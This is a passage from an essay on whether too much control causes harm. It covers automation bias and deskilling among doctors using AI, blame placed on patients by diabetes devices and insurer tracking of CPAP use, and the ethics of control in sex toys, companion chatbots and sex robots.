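Article 14 assumes that a competent person who understands a system can resist it when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the other forty were wrong.

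| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. This was a small laboratory study, and real software doesn't get 30 per cent of its suggestions wrong. Rarer errors would do less damage overall but might be harder to catch, because a radiologist who has seen the program be right a thousand times has little reason to doubt it.

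Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and was free to use or ignore advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate mistakes into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice was correct throughout, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since all the doctors had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped. But the result suggests that a legal requirement for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

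These two experiments measured what happens when the AI is wrong. They don't show that doctors do worse with AI in general, because it may also help doctors catch their own mistakes. Measuring the overall effect takes a trial with real patients.

### One reader instead of two

The largest randomised trial of this kind is MASAI, in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists still decided whom to call back.

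Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which women discover between two screenings and screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not clearly worse, and it did. Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. An earlier report from the trial found that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

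So the women were at least as well off with much less human checking. This fits the view that a second reader for every image was more control than most of them needed. Radiologists still made the decisions, but the program's score determined which images got a second reader. This matters because if the program wrongly gives a cancer a score of 3, only one radiologist will see the image, and she will probably know that the program rated it low-risk. The trial measured the combined result and can't show how often she would catch such an error. It also tested one program in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital with junior staff shouldn't assume the same result.

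A German study comes closer to separating the radiologist's contribution from the AI's. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed about 463,000 women in the national screening programme, where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. Radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those who didn't found 5.7. The study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in ways that the statistics couldn't correct. If a radiologist judged an image normal but the program rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the program had labelled normal, and those women would have had a false all-clear if the program had acted alone.

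### Losing the skill to object

Doctors who rely on a machine may lose the ability to catch its errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. After introducing it, the centres performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

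Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards the rate was 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Such a fall after only three months would be alarming if the doctors had simply become worse at looking.

The study compared two periods and wasn't a randomised trial of skill, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain the fall in detection. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which was also less than before. Since AI has usually raised detection in randomised trials, something other than lost skill may have lowered both figures. Or perhaps the doctors could still see the growths but had become used to waiting for a prompt, in which case they would need a change of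 habit more than retraining. The study justifies watching for loss of skill, but hospitals can't use it to estimate how much to expect.

If doctors' skill does fade, nobody will notice while the software works. A hospital could find out by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking the results. Patients in those examinations may lose the benefit of the AI, and they should be told. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known findings would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't show how well they steer the endoscope.

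### Time, a first opinion and a machine that asks questions

The simplest way to give doctors real control is to give them time, but that is also what hospitals have most reason to skimp on. If AI saves 44 per cent of readings, a hospital can employ fewer radiologists, or keep them and let them spend longer on the images where they disagree with the program. If a manager halves the time per image and also expects radiologists to catch the program's errors, they have more to do in less time.

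Another proposal is to have the doctor record her own judgement before she sees the AI's, so that the AI can't influence it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their judgement first apparently defended it. They then agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

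In a trial with 70 doctors, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), it made little difference whether doctors saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. Those who saw it before scored 85 per cent, those who saw it after scored 82 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The gap between the first two groups may be due to chance, so average accuracy gives no clear reason to make doctors go first. The better reasons are that going first keeps them in practice and leaves a record of what they thought, so a hospital can see how often the AI changed their minds for the worse. The German alert is an attractive compromise because it appears only if the radiologist has already called the image normal and the program strongly disagrees.

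Amoroso and Tamburrini want surgeons to learn about automation bias, but the Pakistani trial suggests that a course won't be enough. Practice with planted errors might work better, because radiologists who miss some will see that they are fallible. Explanations could also help, though Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, thinks that rigorous validation can meet part of the need for explainability. Knowing that a program often misses cancers in dense breasts may be more useful to a radiologist than reading its reasons for clearing a particular scan.

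In the handbook's third chapter, Pim Haselager and Giulio Mecacci favour a "reflection machine", which generates questions about the decision a doctor is about to make instead of recommending one. If she diagnoses pneumonia, the questions might be how that fits with the normal chest X-ray, or what she would expect to see if it were a blood clot in the lung. Having to give a reason makes her better able to explain her decision to the patient later. In *Reflection machines*, Cornelissen and colleagues (2022) built a prototype that could generate such questions with little medical knowledge, but they left it to later research to test whether the questions improve decisions.

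*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence from 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. For some of the clinicians, a language model read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious mistake. The clinicians made their own decisions first and could keep them. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the system. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study, so it would be good to have an independent replication.

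The Kenyan system is not quite a reflection machine, since it also points out what may be wrong, but in both the person decides first and the machine then challenges the decision. Both could fail in the same ways. If every decision triggers a question, doctors will soon answer without thinking, as people do with cookie banners. If only decisions that differ from the machine's output trigger one, each question is also a hint, and a doctor may change a correct diagnosis because of it. A designer could add some questions about decisions that match the machine's output, so that a question doesn't always signal an error. The doctor would have to know that the questions are mixed, and the extra ones would take up some of her time.

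## Health: whether control shifts blame onto patients

A person with diabetes may spend an hour or two a year with her doctor. For the rest of the year she treats herself, using devices that also record how well she does it. In the abstract of *Too Much Control*, Di Nucci claims that too much control in healthcare can shift blame and guilt onto patients "in problematic ways". The abstract doesn't give his premises, but the argument may run like this:

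1. New technology gives patients more control over their health.
2. People are responsible for what they control.
3. So when a patient who has this technology gets a bad result, she and others blame her for it.
4. This blame is often unfair, and it can do harm even when it is fair.

Only the conclusion is certainly Di Nucci's. The first premise is close to the starting point of his control paradox, and the other two are reconstructions. The third step also treats being responsible and being blamed as the same thing, which is open to doubt.

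### One high reading, four ways of treating diabetes

Nora, an invented patient, has type 1 diabetes. Her body makes hardly any insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. If she has too little insulin, her glucose rises, which can damage her eyes and kidneys over the years, and if she has too much, it falls and she may pass out. One day, two hours after she eats pasta, her glucose is 15 millimoles per litre, when it should stay below 10.

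At first Nora injects her insulin and pricks her finger to measure her glucose. She decides when to test, guesses how much carbohydrate is in her meals and chooses each dose. The only record is what she writes down or her meter stores, so if her glucose reaches 15 mmol/L at three o'clock after a pasta lunch and she doesn't test, nobody will know. At her next appointment, a blood test shows her average glucose over the past two or three months. Her doctor may blame her for a high average but can't connect it with that lunch.

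Then she gets a sensor under her skin that takes a reading every five minutes. She still makes all the decisions about food and insulin, and now also has to decide what to do about each alarm. The reading of 15 appears on a graph with the time beside it, so her doctor can ask what she ate, and so can her husband if she shares the readings with his phone. *Impact of Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Sharing on Quality of Life* reports a survey of about 300 adults who shared their readings with somebody close to them. Of these, 23.5 per cent felt more judged by that person than before, though 79.5 per cent thought the person now understood better how hard diabetes is.

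Next, Nora gets a hybrid closed-loop system, in which a program uses the sensor's readings to adjust the flow of insulin from a pump. She still has to count carbohydrates and tell the pump to give a dose before she eats. If she forgets, the pump corrects part of the rise by itself, and users in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use* valued it as a safety net for such mistakes. But the pump also logs every dose. Tuesday's record shows her glucose climbing after one o'clock, with no dose before it. Her doctor can see from this that she forgot, whereas when she injected, he couldn't have told a forgotten dose from a bad guess about the pasta.

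A fully closed-loop system would take this task away from her. For *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, Lakshman, Hartnell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who had used one for eight weeks in a trial. Every system on the market was still a hybrid at the time. The participants didn't count carbohydrates or tell the system about their meals. They chose a glucose target, could press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to get more or less insulin for a while, and kept the pump filled and charged. If Nora's glucose reached 15 with this system, it would probably be because the insulin worked too slowly or the program gave too little. One user who later went back to dosing himself said he still sometimes forgot, whereas with the automatic system "it wasn't a fault".

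Nora's glucose will probably improve with each new device, so in one sense her control grows at every step. How much she is blamed depends instead on which tasks she still has to do and how clearly her failures show up in the record. The sensor and the hybrid pump make her lapses visible, while the fully automatic pump removes the most common one. In the terms Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio used for tennis players and corridor lights, she suffers from too much controlling, and a machine that takes over more of it gives her more control and less to feel guilty about.

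A patient could still be blamed for her diet. One person Lakshman and colleagues interviewed ate more junk food because he no longer had to think about every meal, and he saw a risk in that.

### Do people with better devices report more blame?

If the argument is right, patients with more technology should report more blame. In *Type 1 diabetes stigma*, Housby, Kaur and colleagues (2026) surveyed 438 British adults with type 1 diabetes, using a stigma scale that runs from 19 to 95. People who injected their insulin scored 54.5 on average, those with a pump linked to a sensor 58.6, and those with an unlinked pump 60.9. Pump users still scored higher after the researchers allowed for age, sex, weight, anxiety and depression.

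This fits the argument but is weak support for it. The scale also measures embarrassment about being seen with the equipment, and a pump is hard to hide under light clothing. People may also have got a pump because their diabetes was already harder to manage. The researchers told people in the invitation that the survey was about stigma, and only 9 per cent took part, so those who had suffered from it were probably more likely to reply. Only 27 participants didn't use a sensor, which is too few to show whether sensors make a difference.

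Fifty-eight per cent of respondents agreed that some people think they are irresponsible when their management isn't "perfect". This is the kind of blame Di Nucci seems to have in mind. But 68 per cent agreed that some people assume it is their own fault that they have type 1 diabetes. The immune system causes the disease by attacking the pancreas, and eating less sugar is not known to prevent it. People therefore blame patients for things the patients never controlled, with or without a device. Housby and colleagues also found no significant link between stigma and average glucose, so good results seem to give patients little protection from stigma.

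Moral language about diabetes is also older than the newest devices. In interviews reported in *Controlling diabetes, controlling diabetics* (2004), people with type 2 diabetes described themselves and others as disobedient children or as wicked or foolish adults. Type 2 diabetes usually begins later in life and is more common in people who are overweight. *The influence of weight on psychosocial well-being in diabetes* reports that people with type 2 blame themselves for getting ill much more than people with type 1 do, although pumps are more common among people with type 1. Technology is therefore at most one cause of blame, and it may matter more when people are blamed for how they manage the illness on a given day than when they are blamed for having it.

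Patterson, Finnegan and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Ireland for *The Language Used Around Diabetes* (2026). Several dreaded appointments so much that they wanted to keep their readings from their doctors. One man stopped going to his clinic from the age of 18 until he was 24 or 25. So if a doctor uses the record to blame a patient, the patient may withhold readings or stop coming. Some interviewees objected to the word "control". One woman said it implies "you *can* control it", and added that you can't.

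### A breathing machine that reports to the insurer

A bad record costs some patients money as well as embarrassing them. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing while they sleep, and many wear a mask connected to a machine that keeps the airway open with a stream of air. Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, pays for the machine only if the patient uses it. According to Sleep Education's *PAP and Insurance* (2023), the patient must wear the mask for at least four hours on at least 21 days of a 30-day period within the first three months. Many private insurers have copied this rule, and the machines transmit the hours automatically.

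The rule can fail a patient who gets more treatment than one who passes. In a 30-day month, someone who wears the mask for three hours and fifty minutes every night gets 115 hours of treatment and fails, while someone who wears it for four hours on 21 nights and not at all on the other nine gets 84 hours and passes.

In ProPublica's *You Snooze, You Lose*, Eric Umansky, an editor there, says his doctor prescribed him a new mask. The supplier told him that his insurer might not pay for it because he had used the machine for only three hours on Monday and three and a half on Tuesday. He hadn't known that anyone was tracking his use, and he was using the machine so little because he needed a new mask.

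Insurers have a reasonable case for checking. About a third of patients don't use their machines as directed, and the insurers' trade association told ProPublica that a cheaper treatment might suit such patients better. Insurers also usually pause payments rather than end them when a patient falls short, according to SleepDr's *Sleep Apnea Patients Must Show PAP Compliance Before Device Purchase or Resupply*, so the patient can fix the mask problem with a doctor and try again. But the association's spokeswoman said she didn't know why insurers couldn't just ask the doctor. The insurer had only the number of hours, while a doctor would have quickly found out that the mask was the problem.

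Umansky decided when to put the mask on and take it off, so he had some control over those hours. But he had too little, because he couldn't make a bad mask fit or get the mask that would have let him comply. The insurer had gained power over him through his own machine, which is the kind of excess in which control over a thing becomes control over a person.

### When the patient only seems to be in control

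That suggests a general objection to Di Nucci. Patients may be blamed unfairly because others believe they have control they lack. If so, the first premise is false in those cases, and the problem is too little control. The Irish woman who said "you can't" was making this point. Nora can count her carbohydrates correctly and still reach 15 because she has a cold or slept badly.

Health chatbots are a good test because they are supposed to give control to anybody with a phone. A man with a bad headache can ask what is wrong and whether to go to hospital. Bean and colleagues ran a randomised study of such decisions with 1,298 members of the public, using ten invented medical scenarios. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group did not. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* summarises the results. The models did well when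 the researchers tested them alone. But people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care, and were worse at naming the relevant conditions.

People left out information and had trouble using the model's suggestions. The man might write that he has a terrible headache without mentioning that it came on within seconds, because he doesn't know this could mean bleeding around the brain. If the chatbot suggests a dark room and he stays at home, his family may later say he should have described it properly, and blame him for a decision he was never in a position to make well. Even doctors can fail to benefit from a capable model. In a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, access to a model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

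Bean and colleagues studied hypothetical decisions, and a man with a real headache may notice more about it than somebody reading a description. Newer models may also be better at asking what a patient has left out. Still, the result is a reason not to treat access to information as control. A chatbot that asked "How quickly did it start?" would give the man more control and make it fairer to hold him responsible if he ignored its advice.

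So the objection covers the headache, the mask and the cold, but not Nora's forgotten dose. She knew she had to enter the pasta into the pump, she knew how, and it would have taken her half a minute. Her control was real, and the record of it was accurate. If she now feels so guilty that she skips her next appointment, more control won't obviously help her. Di Nucci's claim is most plausible for lapses like this one, where the blame has some basis but does more harm than the lapse.

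### Responsible without being blamed

Someone could accept all this and still deny that patients should have less control. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, in *Responsibility without Blame*, draws on clinical work with people who have personality disorders, some of whom harm themselves or others. Staff need to treat these patients as responsible, because treatment depends on their changing what they do. But anger and contempt tend to drive patients away. Pickard proposes holding patients responsible for what they did, and asking them to do something about it, without directing resentment at them.

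For Nora, this would mean a nurse who says, "You missed the dose at lunch on six days this month. What happens at lunch?" Nora may answer that she eats with clients and doesn't like to take out her pump in front of them. They can then look for a solution, such as dosing in the car before she goes in. A nurse who tells her she isn't taking her diabetes seriously won't find out about the clients. Pretending the doses don't matter would be no better, since only Nora can give them.

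Hospitals face the same choice when their staff make mistakes. *Responsibility Culture* criticises the "no blame culture" in Britain's health service for confusing blame with responsibility, and argues that professionals should answer for errors they could have foreseen and avoided. Justice Everywhere's *How should the NHS respond to professional errors?* explains one of the main arguments against blaming professionals, which is that they stop reporting their errors. The Irish patients who wanted to hide their readings were responding to blame in the same way, so it seems inconsistent to spare professionals blame for this reason but not patients.

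One limit of Pickard's approach here is that a kind nurse can't stop Nora from blaming herself. In *You Get Reminded You're a Sick Person*, a patient explains a high reading by saying "I cheated and I had some McDonald's", and people with diabetes call themselves bad patients for not measuring at all. Several clinicians in that study knew they should call a reading "high" and not "bad", but many used the moral words anyway. Designers could help a little by having an app show what to do next instead of a red warning, but a person who has heard for twenty years that sugar is a sin will probably still feel guilty when they see the graph.

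The other limit of responsibility without blame is that people can be treated badly without anyone resenting them. Nobody at Umansky's insurer was angry with him, but he might have had to pay for his mask under a rule based on how many hours he used it. Responsibility without blame helps with the tone of an appointment, but someone still has to decide what consequences a patient may face for her lapses.

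Vanderbilt University's *Improving Diabetes Care* (2025) recommends moving away from "self-management" towards collective responsibility, and gives the example of Cuba, where a patient and a relative enrol together in a course on diabetes. If Nora's husband also learns to count carbohydrates, he can cook a meal with a known amount, so she has one less thing to guess. If he only gets her readings on his phone, he has more to worry about but no way to help, and she may be among the 23.5 per cent who feel more judged.

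### Whether past lapses should cost a patient her place in the queue

Suppose Nora needs a new kidney after thirty years of diabetes. Paul needs one too, and only one is available. Nora's insulin pump has recorded hundreds of missed doses. Should Paul get the kidney because she missed those doses?

Someone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their own choices will say that past choices should count. If Nora gets the kidney, Paul suffers for her lapses and may die, though he had no part in them. This is a serious argument, because ignoring past choices also harms someone.

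But it needs a fair comparison between the two, and the records don't provide one. Paul lost his kidneys to high blood pressure, and he never wore a device that logged whether he took his tablets, so he may have missed more doses than Nora did. Nora would lose her place because she accepted a device that her doctors recommended. Sensible patients who heard of this would refuse the device or find ways to fool it. The log also doesn't show why Nora missed doses in 2009. She might have been depressed, working nights or careless, and a transplant committee isn't well placed to find out which.

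Rebecca Brown and Julian Savulescu have tried to broaden the philosophical debate about responsibility in healthcare. Pickard (2019), in *Responsibility in healthcare*, welcomes their attempt but asks what the point of it is. That is also a good question for the committee. Taking the kidney away from Nora would come thirty years too late to help her look after herself, and a hospital seems the wrong place to punish her.

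The likely benefit of a treatment is a better reason for giving one patient priority. A new kidney fails if the patient doesn't take the drugs that stop her body from rejecting it, so a committee may ask whether Nora will take them. Her missed doses are weak evidence about this, because taking a tablet twice a day is much easier than calculating insulin for every meal. The committee should also find out whether she would manage with help. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist makes a similar distinction about breathing machines. He calls the four-hour rule arbitrary and wants more leeway for people who are struggling at the start, but he sees no reason why someone who has left a machine unused for years should keep it when another patient would benefit.

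### Patients who want the control

Many patients find control reassuring, though those described so far have mostly suffered from it. In the survey of people who shared their glucose readings, 89.1 per cent said that sharing gave them peace of mind. Of the Italian sensor users in *Exploring usability metrics in continuous glucose monitoring systems*, 67 per cent said that the device made them feel safe, and more than three-quarters felt little or no judgement or anxiety because of it. A review of earlier interviews, *Patient experiences of continuous glucose monitoring and sensor‐augmented insulin pump therapy*, quotes a patient who called it "a privilege of being in control". Most of these people chose to keep using the devices, so those who gave up in frustration are probably missing. Even so, keeping sensors from patients to spare them guilt would make many of them less safe for the sake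 of a minority, and would treat adults as unable to cope with their own readings.

Handing control to a machine is popular too. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports a randomised trial with people who had type 2 diabetes and were on dialysis. Of the 24 who answered the questionnaire, 22 spent less time managing their diabetes with the automatic pump, and 21 worried less about their glucose. A standard questionnaire on the burden of diabetes showed no difference, but these patients had reported very little burden to begin with, so their scores could hardly improve. In the study by Lakshman and colleagues, where people started with more distress, the scores didn't differ significantly either, so the relief users describe in interviews may be smaller or more short-lived than it sounds.

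Some users missed being in charge. One wrote that at first they had lost control of the diabetes and "could only watch as it swung between high and low", though this passed within two weeks. Clinicians in *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* worried that people who rely on a pump will forget how to manage without one if the battery dies. Nora would be wise to practise injecting now and then.

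Patients also want different amounts of control at different times. Participants in *Intermittent Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Type 2 Diabetes Is Preferred* learned a lot from wearing a sensor but preferred to wear it only some of the time. One felt "watched over" by it, and having to make so many small choices gave another a guilty conscience. One user of the fully automatic pump wanted to be able to tell it about a big meal in advance, but not to have to when he ate out. A clinic could easily accommodate both preferences. It would have to let sensor users take the sensor off for a month without writing "non-compliant" in their notes.

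## Sex: control over devices, partners and oneself

Di Nucci makes no claim about sex in the abstract of *Too Much Control*, and Abbink and colleagues name only healthcare and the military as examples when describing the published chapter. Readers have to turn to other work to find out whether people can have too much control in sex, including an older chapter in which Di Nucci defends sex robots for disabled people.

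Whether there can be too much control in sex depends on what a person controls. A woman may enjoy handing her boyfriend the controls of a vibrator, provided she can take them back. If he controlled whether she agrees to sex, he would be abusing her. And if he tries to control his own arousal by monitoring it, he may stop being aroused.

### Handing over the controls

Some sex toys connect to the internet so that a partner can operate them from another city. The user gives up control on purpose, because not knowing what comes next is part of the pleasure. To have meaningful control while someone else operates the toy, she needs to have chosen that person, be able to stop the toy at once without anyone's help, and have good protection against strangers who try to gain access to it.

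Suppose Mia lets Tom control her sex toy from his phone for an evening. If Tom passes the phone to a friend as a joke, the toy will still respond, but Mia hasn't agreed to let the friend control it. The app could make each permission expire after an hour and ask Tom for his fingerprint. But it couldn't stop him from holding the phone while the friend tells him what to press, so Mia still has to trust Tom.

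The manufacturer is responsible for keeping strangers from taking control of a sex device. In October 2020 the British security firm Pen Test Partners described a flaw in the Cellmate, a chastity device from the Chinese company Qiui. The device locks around a man's penis, and his partner can open it with an app. Because the company's servers didn't properly check who was sending a command, an outsider could lock the devices and obtain personal data such as users' locations. The device had no manual release, so a wearer might have needed heavy cutting tools to get out. A few months later, news outlets reported that an attacker had locked some users' devices and demanded a ransom in bitcoin.

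Better checks on the servers would have kept this attacker out. A mechanical release would also have protected the wearer from flaws that nobody had found yet, from a flat battery and from the company going bankrupt. A surgical robot may have to finish a stitch before it can stop safely, but this lock only has to open. Some buyers will object that they want a device they can't open, since that makes the partner's control real. A release behind a numbered plastic seal might satisfy them, because the wearer could break it in an emergency and his partner would see that he had.

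Sex robots raise a more dangerous form of the same problem, because a robot could act on a person who doesn't want it to. As *Touching at a Distance* recounts, the writer David Levy asks how a robot could tell whether a person near it consents to sex. He thinks it might use "sexual scripts", the usual sequences of words and gestures. If the robot got this wrong and assaulted someone, Levy would treat the assault as an accident and leave it to insurance instead of the courts.

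Insurance would pay the victim, but it wouldn't explain why the robot carried on. If a microphone failed despite proper testing, "accident" may be the right word. But if the company let the robot treat a moan as a reason to ignore the word "stop", responsibility can be traced to whoever made that choice. A robot might reasonably use scripts to guess whether its user wants it to go slower, but it should never use them to overrule a refusal. It should also be weak enough for the user to push away.

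### Who controls an AI companion

A companion chatbot plays a friend or lover in conversation. Users can often choose its name, looks and character, and it tends to go along with what they want, so they may feel that they control it. They do have a lot of control within a conversation, but almost none over whether the companion stays the same, because the company can change it at any time. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, one of the best-known companions, removed erotic role-play. Users who had talked to the same companion for years complained that it had turned cold overnight, and some described their reaction as grief. The company later restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

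California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, mostly deals with other dangers. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. New York has required a suicide procedure and regular reminders for users of all ages since November 2025.

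The reminders help someone who is confused about what he is talking to. A lonely man who knows that his girlfriend is software may still spend every evening with her, and he learns nothing from another reminder. He would have more control if the company gave him a copy of his conversations and a month's notice before any big change to her character. The company would still need the power to make urgent changes. If a companion starts encouraging users' suicidal thoughts, the fix should not be delayed by a month because other users like the companion as it is.

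### A partner that can't refuse

Sterri and Earp (2021), in *The Ethics of Sex Robots*, assume that sex robots are mere machines and that people can reliably recognise them as such. If so, an owner cannot wrong his robot, just as he cannot wrong his dishwasher, though they allow that there may be something wrong with producing sex robots.

Most people think sex is permissible only with valid consent. In *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, Eskens points out that sex with animals and unconscious people is wrong because they can't consent, and that robots can't consent either. The natural reply is that the demand for consent protects the interests of animals and unconscious people, and a robot without a mind has no interests to protect.

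Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, accepts that nobody can literally rape such a machine. His argument is about what an act with a robot represents. Suppose a robot looks like a woman, says no, backs away and struggles, and its owner carries on. Since he can't rape a robot, the scene can only refer to raping a woman. Sparrow gives several reasons why it would be wrong to design a robot for this purpose:

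- It may lead to more rapes, because it associates rape with pleasure in the way that advertisers associate a drink with pleasure.
- It expresses contempt for women, whatever its effects.
- A person who regularly enjoys such scenes shows a vicious character, and the robot puts its owner's character at risk.

Sparrow finds the argument about effects convincing but doesn't rely on it, because researchers still disagree after decades of studying pornography and violent games, and some people claim that acting out a fantasy with a machine makes a person less likely to do it to a human. His argument about expression applies even more to the designers than to the owner, since a team has to plan, fund and build the robot over a long period.

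Designers could instead build a robot that always consents. Its owner then can't act out a rape, but Sparrow says the robot represents a woman who never refuses, and the belief that women are always available helps encourage rape. So he thinks there may be no ethical way to build a realistic female sex robot. He suggests making sex robots look like machines, so that sex with one represents only sex with a robot. In Sparrow's view, the community determines what an act represents, so the owner of a realistic robot can't change what sex with it represents by explaining that he is attracted to robots as robots.

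Sparrow's objection to the robot that struggles is hard to reject. His objection to the willing robot is weaker, because the robot might represent one willing woman, as a love scene in a film does, and nobody concludes from one film that women never refuse. Sparrow replies that pornography represents an always available woman only while somebody is watching it, whereas the robot does so all the time. But it's hard to see what the robot represents while it is in storage. People are more likely to get the wrong idea about women from a market full of robots that look like young women and agree to everything. That is mainly an objection to the industry, and Sparrow himself says his argument is stronger against a social practice than against individual acts.

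A robot could perhaps refuse sex and then switch itself off, so that its owner would have to accept the refusal. Some philosophers hope that therapists could use robots to practise such situations. But the owner could still have sex with the motionless robot, which, on one reading Sparrow discusses, represents sex with someone who is unconscious or drugged.

Lily Frank and Nyholm, in *Robot sex and consent* (2017), ask whether a robot that can consent to sex is conceivable, possible and desirable. They suggest that sex between humans and robots might set a good example if both sides could consent. But a robot without consciousness would say "yes" only because its makers programmed it to. A conscious robot's "yes" might be its own, but if its makers had designed it to want whatever its owner wants, they would have bypassed its consent. An owner who insists on complete control therefore can't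 have a partner whose agreement means much.

### Treating a thing as a thing

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her essay *Objectification* (1995), lists seven ways in which one person can treat another as an object:

- Instrumentality: using her as a tool for one's own purposes.
- Denial of autonomy: treating her as unable to decide for herself.
- Inertness: treating her as unable to act.
- Fungibility: treating her as interchangeable with others.
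- Violability: treating her as having no boundaries that one must respect.
- Ownership: treating her as something one can buy or sell.
- Denial of subjectivity: ignoring her experience and feelings.

The owner of a sex robot can treat it in all seven of the ways Nussbaum lists without making a mistake, because it is an object. She doesn't think such treatment is always wrong even between people. A man may use his lover's stomach as a pillow if she doesn't mind and he otherwise treats her as much more than a pillow. If complete control over a robot is bad, it has to be bad for some person, such as the owner, his partners or women in general.

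Carlotta Rigotti, interviewed in Mare's *Why smart sex robots are far from harmless*, fears that a man who owns and dominates a submissive machine may start to see women as property too. But she opposes a ban. Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, has compared sex robots with killer robots and female sex slaves, according to the 2020 review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*. Rigotti says the campaign first called for a ban and now emphasizes public discussion more.

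There is little evidence about whether owners change in this way. *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health* explains that sex robots cost several thousand dollars and have few users, so researchers often study owners of sex dolls instead. Dolls don't answer back or obey orders, so findings about their owners may not apply to robot owners. Sparrow cites an early survey in which more than two thirds of the men said they would use a sex robot and almost two thirds of the women said they wouldn't. These answers are people's predictions about their own behavior, and they don't show how using a robot would affect them.

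Even if sex robot owners were found to have worse attitudes to women than other men, they might have held those attitudes before they bought the robot. A better study would measure attitudes before delivery and a year later, and compare the owners with people still on the waiting list.

No such study is needed if a man orders a robot with the face and voice of a colleague who turned him down. She has grounds for complaint even if he is as polite to her as ever, because he has arranged to have sex with a likeness of her after she refused to have sex with him. Nyholm's distaste was for what total control over a humanlike robot symbolizes in general, but here the control wrongs a particular woman.

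### Robots for people who need help

Some people can't satisfy their sexual needs alone, including some with severe disabilities and some older people with degenerative diseases. Di Nucci's *Sexual Rights, Disability and Sex Robots* begins with the conflict between a universal right to sexual satisfaction and everyone's freedom to refuse sex. If these people had such a right, somebody would have a duty to satisfy them and would no longer be free to refuse.

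Liberman reports that in 2011 Di Nucci proposed charities whose volunteers would freely provide sex. But volunteers can refuse, so an offer that depends on them isn't a right. A robot without a mind has no right to refuse, and the engineers who build it and the nurses who supervise it don't take part in the sex, so Di Nucci thinks a robot could meet the need without violating anyone's rights. It would have to be sophisticated enough to work without a nurse's physical help, but not so sophisticated that it had rights.

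He argues that sex is important enough for a right to sexual satisfaction to be plausible, but he doesn't claim to prove that the right exists. A care home wouldn't need to settle this, since it can provide something good that nobody has a right to.

Di Nucci also answers Sparrow's older argument that nobody may be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. In healthcare, he says, the people who decide to use a robot must find out how it might fail, and they are responsible for failures they could reasonably have foreseen. They are in a better position than a commander because they can refuse to use the robot without disobeying a military order. He also thinks robots may be safer than human carers for vulnerable patients, since engineers can program them to minimise the risk of abuse and staff can monitor them more effectively.

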